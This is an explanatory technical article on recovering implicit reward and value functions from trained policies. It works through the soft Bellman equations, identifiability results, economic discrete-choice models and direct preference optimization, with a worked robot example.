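# Implicit Reward and Value Functions Recoverable from Trained Policies

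## Policies, rewards and the question of what a policy optimizes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical feedback. An engineer supplies a reward function, which scores actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its actions earn a high total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A chess program's policy assigns probabilities to legal moves, and a language model's policy assigns them to possible next pieces of text.

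Researchers normally start with a reward function and derive a policy from it, but one can also start with a policy's probabilities and use some short algebra to compute a reward function for which that policy would be optimal. The algebra also gives a matching value function (an estimate of future reward). It applies even to systems that weren't trained on rewards, such as a network that only learned to continue internet text. Researchers call the computed reward function an implicit reward. It may be an objective the system has, or only a compact description of its behavior.

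### A robot with two battery levels

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* introduces the vocabulary with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the information the robot bases its choice on, here just whether its battery is high or low. The actions are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, and (only when the battery is low) to return to the dock and recharge. After each action, the robot receives a single number called the reward. It gets one point per can, and −3 if the battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue it.

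The chapter leaves the remaining quantities as symbols, so the values here are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Searching yields two cans on average, and waiting yields half a can. Searching at high charge leaves the battery low half the time. Searching at low charge drains the battery completely half the time. When that happens, the robot collects nothing, loses three points and starts again fully charged.

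The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, explains that discounting weights rewards as if the interaction had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. For the robot, we use $\gamma = 0.5$.

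Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose the robot always searches at high charge and always recharges at low charge. Then

$$V(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.5\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{high}) + 0.5\,V(\text{low})\,], \qquad V(\text{low}) = 0 + 0.5\,V(\text{high}),$$

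which gives $V(\text{high}) = 3.2$ and $V(\text{low}) = 1.6$. The Q-values at low charge follow from these, and the last two columns of the table turn them into probabilities in a way explained below.

| Action at low charge | Expected immediate reward | Q-value | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 0.7 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1.3 | 34% | 4.7% |
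| Recharge | 0 | 1.6 | 47% | 95.2% |

Waiting gives the robot the highest immediate reward, but recharging has the highest Q-value because a charged battery lets it collect more cans later. A Q-value therefore combines the designer's reward with the dynamics of the environment and the robot's future actions. Recovering the reward from Q-values requires separating it from the effects of the other two.

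Accounts of reinforcement learning differ on whether the reward is computed inside or outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* always places the computation outside, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The opening diagram of *Reinforcement Learning* places it inside, as a comparison between the agent's internal state and an internal goal, although the book's formal definition assigns the reward to the environment. The equations are the same either way, so they don't settle whether a trained system contains anything like its reward.

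### From scores to probabilities

Neural networks that choose among options usually output one raw score per option, a logit. The softmax function turns logits $z_a$ into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a/\beta)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b/\beta)}$$

The temperature $\beta$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top score. If a network output the robot's three Q-values as logits, softmax would produce the probabilities in the table. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of recharging approaches one.

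Adding 10 to all three logits, an example of a logit shift, doesn't change the probabilities, because the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor. The probabilities in a state therefore determine the differences between logits but not their absolute level.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The robot's entropy is 1.04 at temperature 1, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, and 0.19 at temperature 0.1. Training often lowers entropy. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a language model with 4 billion parameters learning a number-guessing game. Over 20 training steps, its average reward rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and its entropy falls as the model specializes.

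Some methods reward the policy for entropy as well as for task reward, with $\beta$ setting the weight of entropy relative to reward. The optimal policy is then a softmax over soft Q-values, as *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) sets out. Soft Q-values count future entropy as well as future reward.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula:

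$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as $P$ favours outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes its value. For the robot with three actions, the divergence from a uniformly random policy is 0.06 for the policy at temperature 1 and 0.91 for the policy at temperature 0.1. Engineers who tune language models commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the tuned model close to a reference model, usually the model they started from.

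A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. In *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the model is the agent, the state is the text so far, and the actions are the candidate next tokens, which are words or word fragments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the entire completion $y$ as a single action. The two descriptions agree on probabilities, because a completion's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. They agree less well on rewards, because a score for a whole completion can be split among its tokens in many ways.

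### Direct and amortized optimization

Two different controllers could make the robot recharge at low charge. One stores the reward numbers and a model of the battery, and at every step it calculates the expected return of each action and picks the action with the highest. The other stores a two-row table that maps high charge to searching and low charge to recharging. Someone watching the robot in the office as described could not tell which controller it was using.

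In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge named the two sides of this contrast direct optimization and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer searches for a good action in each new situation $s$ by solving $a^*(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. An amortized optimizer fits parameters $\phi$ once, during training, over a whole dataset of situations, and afterwards only evaluates the learned mapping $f_\phi(s)$.

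One academic source of the distinction is *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020), which uses it to classify reinforcement-learning algorithms. Planning methods are mostly iterative, which corresponds to direct optimization, while standard methods that learn a policy without a model of the world are amortized. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that the match is not perfect.

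*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) distinguishes fully amortized models, which map a context to a solution without accessing the objective, from semi-amortized models, which do access it, typically over several rounds of improvement. The advantage of full amortization is speed. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 problems that take 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. The same choice arises with language models. One can sample a hundred completions, score each with a reward model and return the best, or tune the model on those scores until a single sample is usually good.

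An amortized policy does not adjust by itself when circumstances change. If the robot's dock breaks, so that recharging leaves the battery low, a planner that has this information recomputes and waits, since waiting is now worth 1.0 and either alternative is worth 0.5. The table still sends the robot to the broken dock. A neural network is more flexible than a two-row table and may handle cases absent from its training data, but how well depends on how the learned function generalizes. Extra computing time does not help unless something in the system can use it.

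Chess is a strong example of amortization. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) annotated positions from 10 million human games with Stockfish 16, an engine that searches through possible continuations, and trained networks to reproduce its evaluations. Without explicit search, their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Search still improves play. In the same study's tournament, AlphaZero's policy network scored 1777 alone, while the full program scored 2470 with 400 search simulations per move.

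The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest, as two of this study's designs show. One maps a board directly to Stockfish's preferred move without scoring the alternatives, which is plain amortization. The strongest design predicts a winning percentage for every legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. It examines no future positions, but it does maximize a learned stand-in for the objective at run time.

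Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer could learn to carry out the steps of an iterative computation across its layers. Their networks improved with depth up to about 16 layers, which is consistent with that idea but does not prove it. The term "amortized" describes how a system was built and what it receives when it acts, so an amortized system could still be a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself runs an optimization.

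### The puzzle

Without any record of how it was produced, the robot's temperature-1 policy is just three probabilities, 19, 34 and 47 per cent. Their natural logarithms, computed before rounding, are −1.66, −1.06 and −0.76. Adding 2.36 to each gives 0.7, 1.3 and 1.6, the Q-values in the table. The probabilities determine the gaps between these scores but not the constant 2.36, which is the logit shift again.

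The policy used no reward when it acted, and its training need not have used one either. The network might have learned by copying another robot, or an office manager might have typed in the three percentages. Either way, the same percentages give the same logarithms and the same scores.

*Direct Value Optimization* (2025), a paper on improving the reasoning of language models, states the general version as a proposition: a language model "can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function under some reward". The qualifiers "can be seen as" and "some" are important to its meaning. The proposition is a theorem about probabilities, though people are tempted to read it as a discovery about language models' goals.

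### Three claims to keep apart

Much of the confusion goes away once one asks which of three things a person means by "this policy optimizes that reward".

An objective fits a policy's behaviour if it is a reward function under which the observed action probabilities are optimal, given stated assumptions about how reward turns into action. The evidence for such a fit is mathematical. Equivalence proofs show when such a reward exists and how to compute it. Impossibility proofs show how many different rewards fit the same behaviour equally well, so finding one that fits may do little to narrow down the possibilities. An objective that fits in this sense is a descriptive objective, meaning that it reproduces what the policy does, whether or not anything in the policy computes it.

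**The objective predicts behaviour in new situations.** A reward computed from the robot's behaviour on ordinary days predicts that it will wait once it registers that the dock is broken. The planner waits but the table does not, although the reward fitted both beforehand.

In overwhelmingly won positions, the chess networks place many moves in the same top band of winning percentage, so they do not favor the quickest win. One of them once chose a mate in five over a mate in three, and such delays sometimes turn a won game into a draw or even a loss. Someone who had concluded from ordinary positions that the networks maximize their chance of winning would have predicted these endings wrongly. It would have been more accurate to assume that they maximize a coarsely rounded estimate of that chance, one move at a time.

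Experiments matter most for determining what a policy optimizes. Researchers can check whether a reward extracted from a language model correctly ranks new answers on a benchmark. They can train a policy on a known reward, try to recover that reward from the policy's behaviour, and compare the two. They can also measure how consistently a system's choices across many situations follow a single utility function, meaning a fixed scoring of outcomes.

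**Something inside the system encodes the objective and drives the behaviour.** This is easy to verify in the planner, whose memory holds the number −3 for a rescue. If that number is changed to 0, the robot starts searching at low charge, because searching is then worth 2.5, compared with 1.75 for waiting or recharging. An objective with this property is an operative objective. The two-row table holds no such number. One would have to examine the inside of a large network trained to imitate the planner to find out whether it has an operative objective.

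Testing whether a network encodes an objective requires both probes and interventions. A probe is a small model used to predict a quantity, such as expected reward, from the network's internal activity. In an intervention, researchers alter that activity and record how the behaviour changes. Probes alone are not enough because a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network's output may not depend on it. Researchers also need conceptual argument to agree on what would count as encoding an objective before they can measure it.

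A planner's operative objective need not be the one that best fits its behaviour. If its battery model wrongly predicts that searching at low charge is safe, the planner will search at low charge and need rescuing half the time. An observer who assumes the model is accurate will infer that rescue carries no penalty, even though the planner uses a reward of −3 for rescue in every calculation.

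## Proofs that a softmax policy and a soft value function are interchangeable

The claim that some reward fits a policy's behaviour rests on a theorem about entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, where the agent is also rewarded for the entropy of its policy. The theorem states that the best policy is a softmax over soft Q-values, so the soft Q-values determine the policy, and the policy determines the soft Q-values up to an additive constant for each state.

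### A single decision

Suppose a policy must choose among three actions with Q-values 2, 1 and 0, and receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times its entropy. The weight $\alpha$ plays the role of the temperature $\beta$ in the softmax formula above. The policy's score is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) + \alpha H(\pi).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, always taking the first action scores 2, because a policy without randomness gets no bonus. Choosing uniformly at random scores 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. To find the policy that beats both, define

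$$V = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \pi^*(a) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a) - V}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $V$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The second definition rearranges to $Q(a) = V + \alpha \log \pi^*(a)$, and substituting this into the score gives

$$J(\pi) = V - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) use this identity to complete the proof in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. The KL term is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive for every other policy, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy and $V$ is the score it achieves.

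In the example, the exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They sum to 11.107, whose logarithm is 2.408. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities in the table. The average Q-value under this policy is 1.575 and its entropy is 0.832, which also add up to 2.408 (up to rounding).

| | First action | Second action | Third action | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Q-values | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.408 |
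| Probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | |
| Q-values plus 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7.408 |
| Probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | |

The logit shift in the last two rows raises $V$ by 5 and leaves $Q(a) - V$, called the advantage of an action, unchanged. Multiplying a policy's log-probabilities by $\alpha$ gives its advantages, which carry no information about whether the situation as a whole is good or bad.

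### Many decisions

When one decision leads to another, the Q-values depend on what the policy will do later. Three equations then have to hold together:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

$$V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The first two are the soft Bellman equations. They are "soft" because the ordinary Bellman equations have a maximum over actions where these have a log-sum-exp. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the log-sum-exp approaches the maximum and the ordinary equations return.

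*Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) shows that iteration solves the equations. The method starts with a guess for $V$, computes $Q$ from it, computes a new $V$ from that $Q$, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to a single solution.

For the can-collecting robot with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the soft values converge to $V(\text{high}) = 3.96$ and $V(\text{low}) = 2.86$. With these values, the robot at low charge searches 19.1% of the time, waits 39.4% and recharges 41.5%.

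This policy differs from the one that came from applying softmax to the robot's ordinary Q-values, which recharged 47% of the time. Those Q-values were calculated as if the robot would act without randomness from the next step on. The soft values account for both its continued random choices and the bonus it earns for them. The bonus is larger at low charge, where the robot has three actions instead of two, so a full battery is worth only 1.10 more than a low one, down from 1.60. Haarnoja and colleagues stress the same distinction between a policy that maximizes entropy only at the current step and one that also steers towards states where it will have more entropy later.

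### Running the equations backwards

Now suppose the policy is known and the reward is not. Solving the three equations for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that a policy and a function $V$ together determine exactly one reward for which the policy is the entropy-regularized optimum and $V$ is the soft value function. This holds for any $V$ and any policy that gives every action positive probability, as long as the discount factor is below one.

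Most of the proof is substitution. Adding $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ to both sides turns the left side into $Q(s,a)$, so

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s).$$

Substituting this expression into the log-sum-exp gives $V(s)$ plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the sum of the policy's probabilities. That sum is one, so its logarithm is zero, and the log-sum-exp equals $V(s)$, as the soft Bellman equations require. Since those equations have only one solution, the arbitrarily chosen $V$ is the true soft value function for this reward. The softmax of $Q$ then returns the original policy, regardless of how that policy was obtained.

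The robot has five state-action pairs, so its reward function consists of five numbers. Its policy supplies only three independent probabilities, one at high charge, where the robot can search or wait, and two at low charge. That leaves two numbers undetermined, so $V$ can be chosen freely at each of the two states. Cao and colleagues find that, in general, there are as many free numbers as states.

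The simplest choice is $V = 0$ everywhere, which makes the reward the scaled log-probability of the action, $r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$. These rewards are negative (or zero, for a forced move), and the entropy bonus exactly cancels them on average, so every state is worth zero. The table applies this choice to the robot's soft-optimal policy at low charge and compares it with $V(\text{high}) = 3.96$, $V(\text{low}) = 2.86$.

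| Action at low charge | Probability | Reward if V = 0 | Reward if V = 3.96 and 2.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 19.1% | −1.66 | −0.5 |
| Wait | 39.4% | −0.93 | 0.5 |
| Recharge | 41.5% | −0.88 | 0 |

The last column recovers the designer's reward exactly, but computing it requires the right $V$, which can't be determined from the policy. With $V = 0$, recharging is the most rewarding thing the robot can do, whereas under the designer's reward, recharging gives no reward itself and only leads to reward later.

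The two rewards lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the dock breaks, so that recharging leaves the battery low, and the robot learns a new optimal policy under each reward. Under the designer's reward, it now recharges 28.6% of the time instead of 41.5%. Under the log-probability reward, its policy stays the same, because $V = 0$ solves the soft Bellman equations no matter where the actions lead. Cao and colleagues say that assuming a constant $V$ treats the agent as myopic, and they argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption. Further theorems determine which rewards remain possible when an observer sees the same agent in several environments.

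The formula also takes the temperature $\alpha$ as given. Doubling both the reward and $\alpha$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone does not determine the two separately. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual convention of setting $\alpha$ to one and measuring rewards in units of the temperature.

### The same formula in economics

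Economists derived these equations while studying people, decades before machine learning researchers adopted them. The economists' derivation did not assume that anyone likes to act randomly.

The one-step version goes back to models of individual choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people pick each option with a probability proportional to some positive weight. If the weight is the exponential of a utility, the probabilities are a softmax over the utilities. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same form in the 1970s by assuming instead that a chooser always takes the option with the highest total utility, but that part of that utility is a shock the observer can't see. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the probability that an option is chosen is exactly a softmax over the visible utilities.

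Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) extended this to sequences of decisions. Rust studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Replacing an engine cost thousands of dollars, but keeping it risked a breakdown later. Rust wanted to infer from ten years of records how Zurcher weighed that expense against the risk of a breakdown. Rust described this as the inverse of the usual problem of computing an optimal maintenance strategy.

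A model in which Zurcher looked only at mileage implied that he replaced every engine at a fixed threshold, but the actual replacements ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles. Rust thought it inconsistent to add an error term to the model's predictions, because Zurcher would then be optimizing in the theory but departing from the optimum at random in the statistics. Rust instead put random shocks inside the decision problem, as information that Zurcher had and the economist lacked. With Gumbel shocks, the choice probabilities are a softmax over current utility plus discounted future value, and the future value solves a log-sum-exp equation. These are the soft Bellman equations with $\alpha = 1$. McFadden's model is the special case in which today's choice does not affect tomorrow's state.

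Rust's estimation method had to solve these equations again for every set of costs it tried, and one evaluation took about four minutes on an IBM PC. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided this by proving that the map from value differences to choice probabilities is invertible, so observed choice frequencies give the value differences directly. Their worked example concerns couples who decide each year whether to be sterilized. With Gumbel shocks, the difference in value between the two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, the same calculation that recovers logit differences from a softmax.

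Hotz and Miller's inversion also holds for shock distributions other than the Gumbel, so the values it recovers depend on the assumed link between value and choice. An economist who assumed normally distributed shocks would in general compute different value differences from the same choice frequencies.

In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula in a different way around 2008. They looked for the most random behaviour that still matches the observed statistics, which again has softmax form. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes how different the economists' analysis was and calls for the fields to study the connection more closely. The link is now standard. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) treats an entropy weight of one as equivalent to Gumbel shocks with mean zero, and *A Lecture Note on Offline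 RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out first to prove that the two formulations are the same model.

This equivalence weakens any psychological interpretation of the recovered numbers. One agent randomizes because it is rewarded for randomness, while the other always takes the action it considers best, based on information that only it can see. Both have the same choice probabilities, so the inversion formula computes the same rewards for both.

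### The equivalence papers of 2017

Three papers brought these results to deep reinforcement learning within a few months of each other. At the time, the field had two main families of algorithms. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out well. Q-learning methods train a network to predict returns and use its predictions to choose actions.

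Haarnoja and colleagues were interested in robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint torques. They used a neural network for the soft Q-function and treated the policy as an energy-based model, in which the energy of an action is minus its soft Q-value divided by $\alpha$. They wanted a policy that learns all the good ways of doing a task, because such a policy explores better and is a better starting point for learning new tasks. They reported both benefits in simulations of swimming and walking robots.

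Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, concentrated on a single equation, written here for an environment without chance:

$$V(s) - \gamma V(s') = r(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This equation is the inversion formula rearranged. Nachum and colleagues proved that the optimal policy and its soft values satisfy it for every action in every state. They also proved the converse, that any policy and value function that satisfy it everywhere are optimal. Summing the equation along any path, with the appropriate discounts, cancels the intermediate values and leaves an equation that relates the values at the start and end of the path.

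Their algorithm, Path Consistency Learning, minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. It can learn from old data or from another agent's behaviour because the equation holds on any path. In one version, a single network supplies both the policy and the value function, whereas most methods of the time used two, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. Nachum and colleagues report that the algorithm significantly outperformed strong actor-critic and Q-learning baselines on several benchmarks.

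Schulman and colleagues asked about the path of learning as well as its endpoint. They replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty relative to a reference policy $\bar\pi$, which changes the relation between Q-values and probabilities to

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\bar\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

If the reference is uniform, this is the earlier formula up to a constant. Otherwise, an action's advantage is the scaled logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference.

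Soft Q-learning reduces the squared error between $Q$ and an estimate of the return. Schulman and colleagues substituted the right-hand side above for $Q$ and differentiated this error. The resulting gradient has two parts: $\alpha$ times the gradient that a policy gradient method would follow on the regularized objective, and the gradient of a squared error for the value function, which actor-critic methods already use. Soft Q-learning and policy gradient methods therefore update the network's parameters in the same direction on average throughout training, not just at the optimum, provided that the actions come from the current policy and the two parts are weighted correctly relative to each other.

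In experiments on Atari games, that weight made learning unstable for both Q-learning and policy gradients. The theory gives the value error a weight of $1/\alpha$, which was 100 at the usual setting of $\alpha = 0.01$, while Schulman and colleagues normally used 0.5. After they rescaled the two parts of the gradient to match the normal setting, the two methods had almost identical learning curves in most games, averaged over three random seeds. This is good evidence that the decomposition holds with sampling noise and large networks, but weaker evidence for the exact equivalence, since the unmodified version did not train well.

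In another test, Schulman and colleagues compared two forms of soft Q-learning, one with an entropy bonus and one with a KL penalty against a uniform policy. The two objectives differ only by a constant at each step, yet the first seemed to do a little better than standard Q-learning and the second did worse. They attribute the difference to game length, because a positive constant at every step rewards the player for staying alive longer. Adding the same number to all the Q-values in one state never changes the choice made there. Adding a constant to every reward also has no effect on behaviour if the task never ends, but it can change behaviour if the agent's actions affect when the task ends.

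### Where the match breaks down

The inversion formula always returns some reward. Even with the right $V$, this is the reward that trained the policy only if the policy is the optimum of the regularized objective. *A short variational proof of equivalence* (2017) states this condition as part of its result, which holds in expectation and for methods trained to optimality.

A policy partway through training does not meet this condition. Suppose the true Q-values are 2, 1 and 0, but the policy has only reached probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$, the gaps between the recovered Q-values are 0.51 and 0.41 instead of 1 and 1. The policy of the robot that recharges 47% of the time does not meet the condition either. Its designer built the policy from the true reward, but the policy isn't the soft optimum for that reward, so no choice of $V$ will make the formula return that reward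 at $\alpha = 1$.

Many standard algorithms don't optimize the objective this equivalence requires. Schulman and colleagues point out that policy gradient methods often add a bonus for the entropy of the current choice but ignore how that choice affects entropy later. Without any entropy term, an optimal policy typically takes a single action in each state. We can then infer from its behaviour that this action is at least as good as the others, but not how much better it is.

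The formula also fails for such a policy, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A softmax over finite scores gives every action some probability, so only an infinitely negative reward can rule one out. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores to guarantee that a text stops at its maximum length, giving every token except the end marker a score of minus infinity at that point. Finite rewards can nearly rule an action out. With $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 0$, an action with a one-in-a-million chance has a reward of −13.8, and each further thousandfold drop in probability lowers the reward by another 6.9. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves in a general setting that behaviour does not constrain the reward in situations the policy never reaches.

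In practice, policies and critics are also approximations. For continuous actions, Haarnoja and colleagues could not sample directly from the softmax of their Q-network, so they trained a second network to approximate that distribution and used it to choose actions. Applying the inversion formula to the second network's probabilities gives the Q-values whose softmax would produce its behaviour. These match the critic's Q-values only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

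Using one network for both roles removes this gap, since the policy is then a softmax of the network's Q-values by construction. Those Q-values may still be wrong, because only training can make them satisfy the first soft Bellman equation, which ties them to the actual reward and environment. Schulman and colleagues took up their question partly because Q-learning often works well even though its Q-value estimates are very inaccurate. A policy can choose good actions with inaccurate Q-values as long as it ranks the actions well enough, and the inversion formula will then recover those inaccurate values.

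## Direct preference optimization and the policy read as a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, using a version of the inversion formula that includes a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) titled their paper *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

DPO is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, engineers first train an explicit reward model, a network that scores each answer, to agree with people's choices. They then use reinforcement learning to tune the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. DPO learns from the same choices in one stage, without a separate reward model.

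### The derivation

Treat the whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. For each prompt, the second stage of RLHF maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference model. Define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

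Taking logarithms in the second definition and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, as in the earlier proof for a single decision. The reward expression is Schulman and colleagues' formula for KL penalties, with $\beta \log Z(x)$ as the soft value of the prompt.

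Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, but comparisons make it unnecessary. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952, assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Equal rewards imply a 50% chance, and a lead of one point implies 73%. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ occurs in both rewards and cancels in the difference. DPO then replaces $\pi^*$ with the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, and minimizes the negative log-probability of the choices people made:

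$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\,[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Each training step follows the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, with a weight that is larger when the implicit reward is higher for $y_l$ than for $y_w$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the model degenerate.

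They also tested DPO with a known reward by tuning GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's scores as the true reward. At every level of KL divergence from the original model, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores.

### What the theorem covers

Two rewards are equivalent in this setting if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form $\beta \log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero.

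Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, from any reward in the class gives that member. It equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. No other member has this form. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both gave rewards of this form in the class, the rewards would differ by some $f(x)$, and $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ times $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every answer. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so $f(x)$ must be zero.

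Writing rewards this way therefore doesn't restrict the preferences that DPO can describe, but it removes information about how prompts compare. A prompt with only bad answers gets the same normalization as a prompt with only good ones, so an answer with an implicit reward of 0.5 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than an answer with 0.2 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes such rewards as identifiable only up to prompt-dependent shifts, which means there is one free number per prompt, where Cao and colleagues had one per state.

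### The reward belongs to a pair of models

Take $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments. Suppose training doubles the probability of a preferred answer and halves that of a rejected one. The last row of the table keeps the trained policy and changes only the reference model's probability for the preferred answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | Policy probability | Implicit reward |
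|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.069 |
| Rejected | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.069 |
| Preferred, with another reference | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.069 |

With the first reference, the preferred answer's reward is 0.139 higher than the rejected answer's, which implies that 53.5% of people would choose it. With the other reference, the preferred answer's reward changes sign and the two rewards are equal. The implied preference is then 50%, even though the policy still gives the preferred answer four times the probability of the rejected one.

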